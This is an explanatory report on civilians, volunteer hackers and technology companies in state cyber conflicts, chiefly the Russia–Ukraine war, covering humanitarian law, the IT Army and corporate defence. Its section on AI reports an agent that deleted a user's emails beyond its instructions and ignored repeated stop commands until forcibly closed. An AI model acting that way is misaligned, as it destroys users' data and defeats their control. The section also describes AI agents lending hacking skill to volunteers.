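# Private technology employees as participants in state cyber conflicts

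## Who takes part in cyber conflicts between states without being a soldier?

In a cyber conflict between states, governments and people who work for or side with them break into, spy on or disrupt each other's computer systems. Soldiers and intelligence officers do some of this work, and civilians do a good deal of it too. Some are volunteers who attack enemy websites from home. Others are engineers whose employers run networks for a military, or contractors whom a government pays to hack. In a war, a person's role affects whether an enemy may lawfully attack them and whether it may put them on trial if it captures them.

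Civilians worked close to the fighting long before there were computers. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) wrote *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* for the Geneva Academy, a law institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The paper gives two reasons why digital technology draws more civilians in. First, societies now depend on connected systems for many essential services, so an enemy has more to disrupt. Second, taking part has become easy, because a person with a connection and the right tools can act against a country on another continent, and a hacker group can assemble online very quickly.

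### Four routes into a conflict

A volunteer hacker joins one side's cyber operations without belonging to its armed forces or working under contract, as members of the IT Army of Ukraine did after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Volunteers also work against Ukraine. In 2025, politically motivated groups sent floods of traffic to websites in countries that support Ukraine. According to the *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* by NKSC, Lithuania's cyber security centre, they did this mainly for visibility and psychological impact, and less for lasting damage. Some hacker groups are professional or state-sponsored, while others are loose collectives.

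Technology employees can become involved in an armed conflict without choosing a side, because their employer signed a contract with one of the parties. Armed forces rely on technology companies for cybersecurity, data management, communications and logistics. *The Business of Battle* (Horowitz, 2024) gives the example of a firm that studies hackers and passes its findings to a government at war. The firm's analysts may not know who the hackers are or what the government will do with the information.

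Contractors, by contrast, know that they are hacking for a customer. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, eight of them employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company. Prosecutors allege that from about 2016 to 2023 i-Soon broke into email accounts, phones, servers and websites, sometimes at the request of China's police ministry or state security ministry and sometimes on its own, looking for a buyer afterwards. They say it charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox and sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. The defendants were at large when the department announced the charges.

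The last route is to join the military. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technology executives. Its first four members, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, became lieutenant colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Three more joined a year later, including the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Members keep their civilian careers and advise Army leaders part-time on subjects such as munitions supply data and counter-drone technology. The Army's description of their work does not include hacking.

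One person can follow more than one of these routes. Sankar, for instance, is both an Army Reserve officer and the chief technology officer of a company that sells software to armed forces.

### Kinds of cyber activity

Defence means keeping intruders out of a system, finding the ones who get in, and repairing the damage. It also includes sharing threat intelligence, which is information about who the attackers are and how they work.

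Offensive operations usually begin with a break-in and differ in what the intruder does next. President Trump defined the two main types in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum on hiring companies to hack foreign criminal groups. In an access operation, which the memorandum calls a "Cyber Surveillance Operation", someone enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information, and tries to remain undetected. An effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or the data on them, and may be prepared using information from an access operation. The two types overlap slightly, since the memorandum allows temporary disruption in an access operation if nobody intends to cause physical effects or impair the use of the equipment.

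The simplest effects operation is the denial-of-service attack. The attacker sends a site or service so many requests, usually from machines the attacker has already compromised, that it stops responding to real users. This suits volunteers partly because it doesn't require breaking into the target. Data-wiping malware does far more harm. From 2012 onwards, attackers used a program called Shamoon against government and company targets in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It erased the hard drives of the computers it infected and led to large network shutdowns. Many suspected Iran, but *The Sound of Silence* (Sander, 2019) notes that neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar had publicly blamed any state.

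According to Sander, a destructive operation differs from espionage in its payload, the part that runs once the intruder is inside. The payload destroys data instead of copying it. Both kinds of intruder can get in the same way, so a defender who finds one in a network often cannot tell whether it is there to spy or to destroy.

### Why private companies own so much of the network

Private companies own much of the equipment on which these operations take place. They built data centres, cables and satellite links to sell services to civilians. Armed forces need the same things, and buying from these companies is generally cheaper and faster than building a separate system. Governments also outsource work that soldiers used to do. As a result, according to Horowitz, private firms often manage and secure the technology that both armies and civilians rely on.

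A data centre on a belligerent's territory might store military files and keep a heating plant running. Lawyers call this a dual-use object. If it contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, the enemy may lawfully attack it, subject to the other rules of war. A missile could kill the technician on duty, and a cyberattack on the building could cut off the heating in winter and injure or kill people who have nothing to do with the war.

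### Armed conflict, combatants and civilians

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what the parties to a war may do. Its core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. The ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law?* distinguishes it from the United Nations Charter's rules on whether a state may use force at all. Humanitarian law binds all sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Apart from a few duties, such as teaching the rules to soldiers, it applies only during armed conflict.

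An armed conflict between states begins when one uses armed force against another, even if no one declares war. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions deliberately avoided the word "war" because a government can always claim that it is only carrying out a police action or defending itself. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) interprets the term to include a one-sided attack and fighting of any intensity. Force used by mistake does not count, nor does force used by a private person who is not acting on behalf of a state. The standard is higher when a state fights an armed group, because the group must have some organisation and the violence must be intense.

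Whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact, and the conflict can start on a different date from the one most people remember. The CyberPeace Institute's *Law & Policy* dates the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine to 2014, eight years before the full-scale invasion.

In an armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires the parties always to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants. They must also distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out the rules that bind states through their general practice, whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Under these rules, all members of a party's armed forces are combatants, except medical and religious personnel. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and there is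 no intermediate category for people who fight with computers.

Combatants may lawfully fight, and a captor may not prosecute them merely for doing so, but the enemy may attack them at any time. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and lawyers use a three-part test to decide when that happens. Humanitarian law does not forbid adult civilians to take part, but it does not give them a combatant's immunity if they do.

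Volunteers, company employees and contractors are normally civilians, unless they belong to an organised armed group that fights for one of the parties. A technologist who joins a reserve force becomes a member of the armed forces. Civilians who hack in the context of an armed conflict must obey humanitarian law just as soldiers must, and may not, for example, target a hospital.

"Attack" has a narrower meaning in humanitarian law than in computer security. It means an act of violence, and several states and the ICRC hold that a cyber operation qualifies only if it can be expected to cause death, injury or damage. They disagree on what counts as damage. Some states require physical damage, so the rules on attacks would not cover an operation that only halted a civilian factory's production line. The ICRC and several other states also count non-physical damage. A denial-of-service attack may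 therefore not be an attack in the legal sense, although humanitarian law still forbids directing cyber operations at civilian objects.

### The same intrusion in peacetime and in war

If a contractor breaks into a foreign defence ministry's mail server in peacetime and copies the messages, the government that hired the contractor regards this as espionage, and the government that lost the messages can treat it as a crime. The United States treated i-Soon's alleged hacking as a crime, issuing indictments and offering a reward of up to $10 million. The company's alleged targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, as well as organisations in the United States. According to interface's *Cyber red flags*, states may largely accept political espionage of this kind in peacetime. *'Hybrid threats', 'grey zones', 'competition', and 'proxies'* (D'Cunha, Ferraro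 and Rodenhäuser, 2025) lists espionage among the activities that do not by themselves trigger an armed conflict in law.

If the two countries are already at war when the contractor does the same thing, the break-in may be part of the hostilities. Greipl and colleagues cite experts who advised the ICRC on this question and thought that interfering with military computer networks could do enough harm to meet one part of the test, even if the intruder only exploits the network and does not attack it. The other parts must also be met. But the contractor now has to consider whether the enemy may lawfully respond with force, which was not an issue under the law of war in peacetime.

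Hospitals are a second case. During an armed conflict, humanitarian law prohibits a cyber operation against a medical facility if the operation is connected to the conflict. In peacetime, the same operation would not necessarily start an armed conflict, and if it did not, only peacetime rules would apply. Even during a war, a criminal gang that extorts money from a clinic for reasons unrelated to the war is not taking part in it.

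Experts generally accept that a cyber operation could start an armed conflict by itself if its physical effects resembled those of conventional weapons. The ICRC considers the law undecided on operations that only disrupt or disable digital infrastructure.

Some cyber operations take place within armed conflicts. *Twenty years on* (2022) notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have all disclosed using them against the Islamic State group. But Sander wrote in 2019 that the vast majority of hostile cyber operations neither amount to a prohibited use of force nor occur within an existing armed conflict. Chatham House, the London policy institute, likewise describes most state operations as persistent, low-level intrusions.

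More recent European figures support the same conclusion, though they also cover people who do not work for states. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, espionage and preparation for later operations account for 38% of the activity recorded against EU bodies, and ordinary cybercrime for 30%. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, found only 11 operations in 2025 at the two highest levels of their intensity scale, down from 18 in 2024. That count probably understates the danger somewhat, because it leaves out a severe attack on Poland's energy grid that defenders stopped in time. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026), from EuRepoC, which tracks cyber incidents, adds that operations that each stay below the threshold of armed conflict can still be disruptive together.

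The law of war therefore barely applies to most hacking on behalf of states, which is instead subject to national criminal law and the peacetime rules between states. The hardest cases are operations that begin in peacetime to prepare for a possible war. Volt Typhoon is the public name for a Chinese campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. US intelligence agencies assessed that its purpose was to "preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict", MeriTalk reported. A hacker who gains such access in peacetime risks prosecution in the country whose systems they entered. If war comes, someone else may use that access to shut down a power station, and humanitarian law will govern that act.

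## What have volunteer hacking armies done, and how much did it matter?

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Ukraine had no military cyber command. Within two days Yegor Aushev, who had co-founded three Ukrainian technology companies, suggested a volunteer cyber army to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation. Fedorov announced it on 26 February, writing "We are creating an IT army" on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter. Each post included a misspelt link to a Telegram channel.

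In *The IT Army of Ukraine*, Soesanto (2022) reconstructed the group's founding from public posts. Fedorov had asked on Facebook and Telegram for designers, copywriters and marketers as well as security specialists. But the first task, posted on the channel that afternoon, was to attack 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites by any means, including denial of service. Nobody outside the group knows why the plan narrowed so quickly.

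### How the IT Army works

An administrator posts the web address of a target, often with its IP address and the ports on which it accepts traffic. Volunteers enter these details into attack software, and other Telegram groups copy them. On 18 March 2022, for example, the administrators posted the details of a Chechen ministry's newspaper at 3.50 p.m. A second group had them three minutes later, and five more had them by 8 p.m. Smaller groups sometimes added details of their own. Eight days after the IT Army named ASNA, a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies, as a target, a student group published two more of its IP addresses and told its members to attack until 1 p.m.

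Volunteers don't need to know how to hack. In March 2022 the administrators began promoting Liberator, a free attack program from the team behind disBalancer. That service had previously used its members' computers to protect websites from denial-of-service attacks. The team belonged to Hacken, an Estonia-based security company that Aushev co-founded. The IT Army later offered its own program, the IT ARMY Kit, which starts automatically, updates itself and runs in the background.

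The IT Army also has an inner group that does the skilled work. Soesanto thinks it probably includes defence and intelligence personnel. In May 2022 it broke into RuTube, Russia's competitor to YouTube, and by its own account changed the administrators' passwords, locked staff out of the server rooms and deleted "dozens of petabytes" of data. RuTube was offline for almost three days and seems to have recovered fully from backups within the week. The IT Army's ordinary subscribers learned about the group's earlier break-ins only when it published videos about them.

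How far the government directs the IT Army is disputed. In March 2022 the ministry listed it as one of three services it had created to fight Russia online, and a ministry official explained to a journalist how the channel's "curators" set the tasks. Later, in The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*, the ministry described the IT Army as a separate volunteer community, and an official at Ukraine's national cyber security centre said that the government assigns it no tasks, although members sometimes offer their help to intelligence officers directly. The group's spokesman, who uses the alias Ted, also says that any cooperation is unofficial and personal, but he told Euromaidan Press that people associated with the ministry had joined the organisers in the early days.

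Soesanto doesn't believe that Ukraine's intelligence services would let a force of this size operate freely in wartime, since it could easily interfere with their own operations. He also points to security-camera footage that the IT Army published in April 2022, which showed Russian soldiers in Belarus posting parcels of looted goods home. Two months later, Ukraine's cyber police, working with the security service, used the same footage to identify ten soldiers. Somebody must have passed it between the IT Army and the authorities, though it isn't clear in which direction.

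### How many people took part

News reports often said the IT Army had 300,000 members. This was the number of subscribers to its Telegram channel, which peaked at 307,165 on 26 March 2022 and had fallen to 259,225 by 10 June. Anyone could subscribe, and Ted says some were merely curious while others were Russians trying to find out what was coming next.

Other figures suggest a much smaller active force. The official chat, where volunteers helped each other with technical problems, had about 3,200 members. The makers of Liberator claimed that it had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that only 3,000 to 6,000 people were running it at any given time. One set of attack instructions received 240,000 views but replies from only 197 users. Russia's foreign ministry said that over 65,000 "sofa hackers" from abroad regularly took part, but it had an obvious interest in exaggerating foreign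 involvement. According to Soesanto, even the IT Army doesn't know its size, but the number of people attacking at any one moment was probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

### What researchers measured

In 2022 some commentators expected civilians to fight the first full-scale cyberwar. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, tested this with data from the two months before the invasion and the four months after it. They gathered reports of website defacement, in which an intruder replaces a page with a message, from five archives where defacers show off their successes. To measure denial-of-service attacks, they used a network of about 50 decoy servers. Many attackers pose as the victim and send small requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. When an attacker tried this with a decoy, the researchers could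 record the victim's address. They also collected 441 announcements from the IT Army's channel and interviewed two defacers.

On the day of the invasion, defacers hit 209 Russian websites, and one person defaced 178 of those. Russian sites made up 14.5% of all defacements recorded that day, up from 0.6% the day before. The surge was over in about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks on Russia rose about a week after the invasion, peaked on 6 March with 1,137 victims and declined sharply after about a month. Attacks on Ukraine peaked on 31 March with 1,296 victims.

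Most of the defaced sites were unimportant, because the defacers scanned Russian and Ukrainian web addresses automatically and broke into whichever sites had a common flaw. Few of them seem to have cared much about the war. Of the messages they left on Russian and Ukrainian sites, 4.9% supported Ukraine, 1.7% supported Russia and 46% were for amusement or reputation. "I join fast and leave fast," said one of the two interviewees. He and his team had run out of targets and lost interest, and one of the two had also become afraid of arrest.

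The IT Army had little influence on the hackers who defaced websites. Only 59 of the 3,845 targets it promoted were defaced, none of them on the day they were announced. Denial-of-service attacks hit more of its targets, with 707 of the 2,291 IP addresses it promoted (31%) attacked at some point. Vu and colleagues conclude that the IT Army had considerable influence on these attacks, but few came on the day of the announcement, so some may have been unrelated to it.

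Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025) used similar methods in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* and found the same pattern in the conflict that began with the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. They counted 1,791 defacements of Israeli sites and 25 of Palestinian ones, and only about five defacers were still active after three weeks. There were 15 to 20 times fewer denial-of-service attacks than in the war in Ukraine. A group called the Cyber Army of Palestine copied the IT Army's methods and attracted about 13,000 subscribers, but its announcements dwindled to almost nothing after the first month.

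Some volunteer operations in that war were more than trivial. AnonGhost, a pro-Palestinian group, distributed a fake version of an app that warns Israelis of incoming rockets. The fake app gave users false warnings and secretly collected their personal information. Counts of defacements and traffic floods don't include operations like this.

The decoys also miss much of what the IT Army does, because they record only attacks bounced off other servers. The commands that Soesanto found in the Telegram groups instead made volunteers' computers flood websites with ordinary web requests, which the decoys can't detect. The Ukrainian data also end in June 2022. They are convincing evidence that casual defacers got bored, but much weaker evidence of what a smaller, better-organised group did over the following years. Volunteers' reactions to the IT Army's posts fell steeply in spring 2022, but a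 program running in the background can keep attacking after its owner has stopped reading the channel.

### Outages in systems that businesses depend on

The strongest evidence for a lasting economic cost comes from attacks on systems that a whole industry has to use. One is EGAIS, the Russian state system that certifies and taxes every bottle of alcohol. A subscriber to the IT Army's chat suggested it as a target three times in April 2022, and the administrators put it on the target list for ten days from 2 May. Producers and distributors told the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* that they could not ship their products. According to Security Affairs' *Ukraine IT Army hit EGAIS portal impacting Russia’s alcohol distribution*, factories could not accept tanks of alcohol, and many stopped all shipments to warehouses.

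In September 2023, an attack disrupted Leonardo, a booking system for Russian airlines. The Kyiv Independent's *Minister* reports that Rostec, the state-owned company that operates Leonardo, confirmed that passengers had been unable to use booking services or check in. Fedorov publicly credited the IT Army and said the attack had "paralyzed" Russia's largest airports, which is more than Rostec confirmed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes another case in which Russian internet providers acknowledged that Ukrainian hacker groups had taken the largest telecom operators in occupied Ukraine offline.

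The IT Army was still active in October 2025, when it announced on Telegram that it would attack Russia's Mercury system and related systems from 22 October, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Russian food companies need an electronic certificate from Mercury before they can deliver meat, milk or eggs. One company manager said that goods stopped moving for half a day and that businesses lost money because there was no emergency procedure for shipping without the certificates. The regulator denied any prolonged disruption. The Record wrote that no group had claimed responsibility, but it seems to have missed the Telegram post.

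A military agency has reportedly attacked such systems too. The targets of a three-day series of attacks included Chestny Znak, Russia's national product-labelling system, and the customs and tax services. A Ukrainian intelligence source cited in Ukrinform's *Ukraine's HUR launches massive cyberattack, disrupts key Russian state services* attributed the attacks to HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The customs service acknowledged a denial-of-service attack but described the result as "complications in information exchange". A Russian company that cannot ship its goods may therefore be unable to tell whether volunteers or a military agency is responsible.

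The IT Army's totals are harder to accept than these individual cases. Two years into the war, it claimed to have affected more than 400 Russian companies in the previous year, while the CyberPeace Institute had attributed 92 attacks to it over both years. The two figures measure different things, since one attack on a payment system can affect many companies, but many of the group's claims are difficult to verify. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that documented attacks by the group have decreased since 2022 as other Ukrainian hacktivists formed their own groups.

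### A passing nuisance or a lasting cost?

Soesanto and Vu and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they studied different people. The defacers Vu and colleagues measured were hobbyists and small-time criminals whom the war distracted for a few weeks. Soesanto studied the IT Army, an organisation that had a government's backing or at least worked alongside one. Soesanto later argued in the journal *Survival* that the IT Army could become an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled attacker who pursues the same targets over a long period.

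Its techniques have not changed much. Ted says more destructive attacks would require a complete overhaul, which is difficult with thousands of part-time volunteers in many countries. But the organisation has become more professional. It now has one team that gathers intelligence and chooses targets, another that writes software and a third that deals with the public. Its early targets included cinemas and food delivery services, and it later concentrated on banks, payment systems and telecommunications.

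Ted hopes to disrupt business and make Russian companies spend more on defence, but he doesn't expect any of this to win the war. Serhii Prokopenko, the official at the national cyber security centre, goes further, saying that hacktivists forced Russia to divert resources from attacking Ukraine to defending itself. This is plausible for the first weeks, when Russian companies were unprepared, but he gave no figures and Ukraine has an incentive to praise its volunteers.

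It is therefore believable that volunteers have imposed a modest but lasting cost on Russia. They have interrupted some important Russian services for hours or days at a time, and have kept doing so for years at little expense to themselves. The amount this has cost Russia is unknown, because most accounts come from businesses that lost sales, officials who wanted to play down the damage, and hackers who wanted credit. There is little sign that these attacks have affected the fighting.

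Attacks on Russian companies haven't faded. In July 2026, the Russian technology news site CNews reported in *Кибератаки на российские компании перестали быть примитивными. Теперь почти половина* (2026) that over 40% of denial-of-service attacks on Russian companies were sophisticated, and that IT incidents in the first half of the year were up 168% from the same period of 2025. These figures don't distinguish attacks by volunteers from those by criminals or intelligence agencies.

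More recently, SkyNet, a large internet provider in St Petersburg, said that a denial-of-service attack had disrupted its network from 6 October 2026, and customers were still reporting problems a week later (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian internet provider SkyNet reports outages after cyberattack claimed by Ukrainian hackers*). BO Team, a Ukrainian group separate from the IT Army, claimed responsibility. It also said it had disabled more than 15,000 network devices, which SkyNet has not confirmed.

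### The groups on Russia's side

Killnet and NoName057(16), the best-known pro-Russian volunteer groups, have both carried out sustained denial-of-service campaigns against Ukraine and the countries that support it. In October 2022 Killnet called for attacks on US airports, and several airports' public websites temporarily went down, but flights were not affected. *Partial Mobilization* (2023), a study of how material spreads between Russian news sites and Telegram, includes a similar appeal for "everyone" to attack civilian networks in the United States, including airports, weather centres, stock exchanges and the health care system.

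NoName057(16) keeps volunteers from losing interest by paying the most productive ones in cryptocurrency. Volunteers install a program called DDoSia, which downloads the current targets and attacks them automatically. The group's campaigns have continued for years, long after the casual defacers of 2022 gave up. Taking a government website down for an afternoon does little lasting harm, but it brings the group attention.

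Cyber Army of Russia Reborn is more worrying. In 2024 Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, linked it to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit that had caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The group had posted videos of someone changing the settings of industrial control systems, which operate physical equipment. In January 2024 it claimed responsibility for making water tanks overflow in two small towns in Texas. The US Treasury sanctioned two of the group's members that July. It said the overflow had wasted tens of thousands of gallons of water, but that the group's lack of skill had so far prevented major damage.

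On both sides, then, a group that looks like a crowd of volunteers may be partly a cover for an intelligence service. Newer groups are no easier to assess. The IT Army of Russia, which appeared in March 2025, claimed to have broken into Ukraine's national postal operator and stolen a database of its users. The operator's mobile app did go down, but The Record could not verify the rest.

### What AI could change

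Lack of skill has limited what volunteers can do. The defacers' tools worked only on sites with common, unpatched flaws, and Ted's volunteers mostly flood websites because almost anyone can do it. AI models can now supply some of the missing skill. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes three hypothetical volunteers: one asks a model to write an attack script, one approves each step that an AI agent proposes, and one only sets a goal and leaves a team of agents to choose the steps. The technology for all three cases exists.

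In 2024, researchers showed that a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a test set of known software flaws when given their public descriptions. By then, Russian military intelligence was already using language models for research and routine scripting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected software companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software first. The model, one of the most capable of its time, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Saito and colleagues expect similar abilities to spread to civilians.

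This would probably make little difference to denial-of-service attacks, which depend mainly on how much traffic the attackers can send. It could matter a great deal for break-ins like the one at RuTube, which have so far required specialists. It might also make volunteers harder to control, because an agent can go beyond its instructions. In February 2026 a user told an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, to look through an inbox and only suggest emails to delete. The agent started deleting emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop, until the user forced the program to close. A volunteer who sent a similar agent into a Russian company's network might not notice such a mistake in time.

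## What did technology companies and their staff do to defend Ukraine?

While volunteers attacked Russian websites, employees of technology companies helped to defend Ukrainian networks. Most of them worked remotely, often using products their companies already sold. Some companies, such as the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, knew the country well because they had tracked Russian hackers there since at least 2014. Others had no Ukrainian contacts.

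Fedorov, the minister who announced the IT Army, says he sent more than 4,000 requests for help to companies, governments and other organisations in the first month of the full-scale war. In *Building the digital front line*, a study for the Atlantic Council in Washington, Schroeder (2025) asked executives why their companies agreed to help. Nearly all said the war had an obvious right and wrong side. Many companies also had staff and customers in Ukraine to protect, and the US companies that gave the most direct help had no significant business in Russia to lose.

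The companies also had something to gain. An executive at a US cybersecurity nonprofit told Schroeder that access to Ukrainian networks was "a gold mine" for threat intelligence companies because it let them study Russian methods. Egon Rinderer, chief technology officer of the US company Shift5, told SIGNAL Media that he knew executives who had travelled to Ukraine very early in the war to provide technology and training. He described such help as "not entirely selfless", since the companies got valuable feedback on their products.

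### Moving government data abroad

Ukrainian law used to prohibit government bodies from keeping data in the public cloud, meaning servers rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They kept it on servers in their own buildings, where a missile could destroy it. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion.

Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that within ten weeks, the company's staff and more than 90 Ukrainian officials responsible for digital services had moved many of the central government's most important systems to the cloud. The work covered 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Microsoft valued the free services it committed to this work at $107 million, and all its help to Ukraine by June 2022, including aid for businesses and refugees, at $239 million. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence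 Evolution* (2026), from NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, puts the company's technical support at more than half a billion dollars. These sums include services that Microsoft normally sells, so they don't measure what the help cost the company.

Amazon moved critical government data to European data centres too. It also supplied Snowballs, portable storage devices for carrying large amounts of data.

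One of Russia's early cruise missile attacks hit a Ukrainian government data centre, and Russian forces seized data centres and network equipment in the occupied city of Kherson. Cloudflare prepared for such seizures by moving its encryption keys and arranging for its local servers to become useless if someone disconnected them, according to Beecroft's (2022) study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*.

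### How Microsoft responded to a wiper

On 23 February 2022, hours before the ground invasion, Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts detected a new wiper, a data-erasing program like Shamoon, on Ukrainian computers. The analysts, some of whom were in Redmond, Washington, named it FoxBlade. Russia's Sandworm unit had launched it against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

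Attacks like this usually began with a deceptive email or similar trick that let the hackers into the network. They then took control of hundreds of computers and used software to spread the wiper to thousands more. Defenders who recognised the wiper early could therefore save most of an organisation's machines.

Microsoft receives security data from its customers' devices and cloud services around the world, which helps its analysts notice unfamiliar programs. They then write a signature, a description that lets Microsoft's Defender antivirus software recognise the program. Microsoft sends the signature to customers' computers, where Defender blocks the program. Microsoft says that its analysts repeatedly produced new signatures within a few hours during the war. This can stop a wiper from spreading, but it can't restore data it has already destroyed.

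Attackers can also evade signatures by changing a program enough that it no longer matches them. Microsoft's analysts realised that another Defender feature, controlled folder access, would help against the Russian wipers because it stops untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders. Normally an organisation's own administrators have to turn it on, and in wartime getting to the machines could be dangerous. The Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let Microsoft employees turn it on remotely on devices throughout the government and across the country.

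Sometimes software blocked an attack without human intervention. In March 2022, Sandworm aimed a wiper at a shipping company in Lviv that had connected Defender to Microsoft's cloud. Machine-learning models compared data from the company's network with data from the cloud and blocked the wiper on first encounter. Computers without the cloud connection lacked this level of protection.

By June 2022, Microsoft had seen attempts to use eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies, and it acknowledged that some had succeeded. In Zero Day's *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict* (2022), the company said it had done only defensive work, although lawyers disagree about whether defending a military's networks can cause employees to lose their protection from attack.

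### Keeping websites and the power grid running

In 2022, defenders found a program called Industroyer2 on the networks of regional electricity suppliers, hours before it was due to cause damage and probably blackouts. ESET, a Slovak security company, worked on the case with CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyber emergency response team. Cisco's Talos threat intelligence team gave critical Ukrainian customers round-the-clock support, and Mandiant's staff hunted for intruders in government networks.

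Google and Cloudflare protected websites from denial-of-service attacks. Their systems receive traffic before it reaches a site and filter out the attack traffic. *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity*, an Oxford University study by Axon, Saunders and colleagues (2025), reports that Google was shielding more than 150 Ukrainian websites in 2022. Cloudflare provided its tools for free.

One project dealt with GPS jamming rather than a cyberattack. Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, used GPS signals to synchronise its substations, and Russian jamming of those signals was causing power cuts. Joe Marshall, a security strategist at Cisco Talos, led the project, which built a network switch to keep the grid running without GPS. A US official, contacted by phone, found space for the first batch on a cargo shipment to Poland. The switches went on to Ukraine by train, and Ukrenergo's engineers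 installed them.

The switches had to be in Ukraine, but their designers could work from elsewhere. Most companies preferred to work remotely. Executives told Schroeder that they avoided projects that required new equipment or staff on the ground unless a government could help with transport and security.

Companies also had to consider whether their ordinary products could help Russian forces. Early in the invasion, researchers in California used Google Maps traffic data and radar images to work out where Russian troops were moving. Google then turned off live traffic information in Ukraine to prevent its use in planning military operations, and an internal task force looked for similar problems in other products. In November 2024, however, Ukrainian officials accused Google of revealing the positions of air defence systems near Kyiv in a Maps update, and the company contacted the government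 to deal with the problem.

### Starlink and the attack on Sevastopol

SpaceX's Starlink service connects users to the internet through satellites, so it can work where bombing has destroyed cables and phone masts. SpaceX had been working with Ukraine for several weeks and was waiting for formal approval when Fedorov tweeted at Elon Musk, who runs the company, on 26 February 2022 to ask for terminals. Musk replied within 12 hours that the service was active in Ukraine, and the first truckload of terminals arrived two days later. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had treated Fedorov's tweet as the approval.

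Ukraine needed the Starlink terminals because Russian hackers had disrupted another satellite network, Viasat, an hour before the invasion. By July 2022 the Ukrainian army was using about 4,000 terminals and had asked for 6,700 more. Fedorov called Starlink "the blood of our entire communication infrastructure".

In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote in 2023 that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians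 had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea and that Musk had declined to switch it on.

The correction matters because cutting off a customer during an operation is worse than refusing to extend a service. But in both versions, the head of a private company decided whether a Ukrainian attack could go ahead, based on his own judgement about escalation.

In February 2023 Shotwell said SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, adding that "our intent was never to have them use it for offensive purposes". One reason for caution is that Russia might treat Starlink as a military objective because it has both civilian and military uses. By the time Shotwell spoke, SpaceX had announced Starshield, a separate network for governments.

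Ukraine also had reason to worry about Starlink's funding. In October 2022 Musk said that the war had cost SpaceX $80 million and that the company could not pay for the service indefinitely. He changed his mind a day later. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, so the US government was then paying for at least part of it.

### Palantir's battlefield software

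Palantir was willing to work much closer to the fighting. Its software combines satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground, and Ukrainian commanders use it to find targets. In February 2023 Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". This claim is difficult for anyone outside the Ukrainian military to check, and Palantir had a commercial interest in making it.

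Palantir had a reputation to repair, and Schroeder cites a *TIME* article arguing that work in Ukraine helped the company seem less like a "shadowy data-mining spy contractor". Clearview AI probably had a similar motive. European regulators had repeatedly penalised it for privacy violations, but it received favourable press when Ukraine used its facial recognition software to identify Russian soldiers, including dead ones.

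Ukraine encouraged companies to see the war as an opportunity. Fedorov called the country "the best test ground for all the newest tech", and one executive said governments were more willing to buy a product after seeing it used there.

### Coordinating the help

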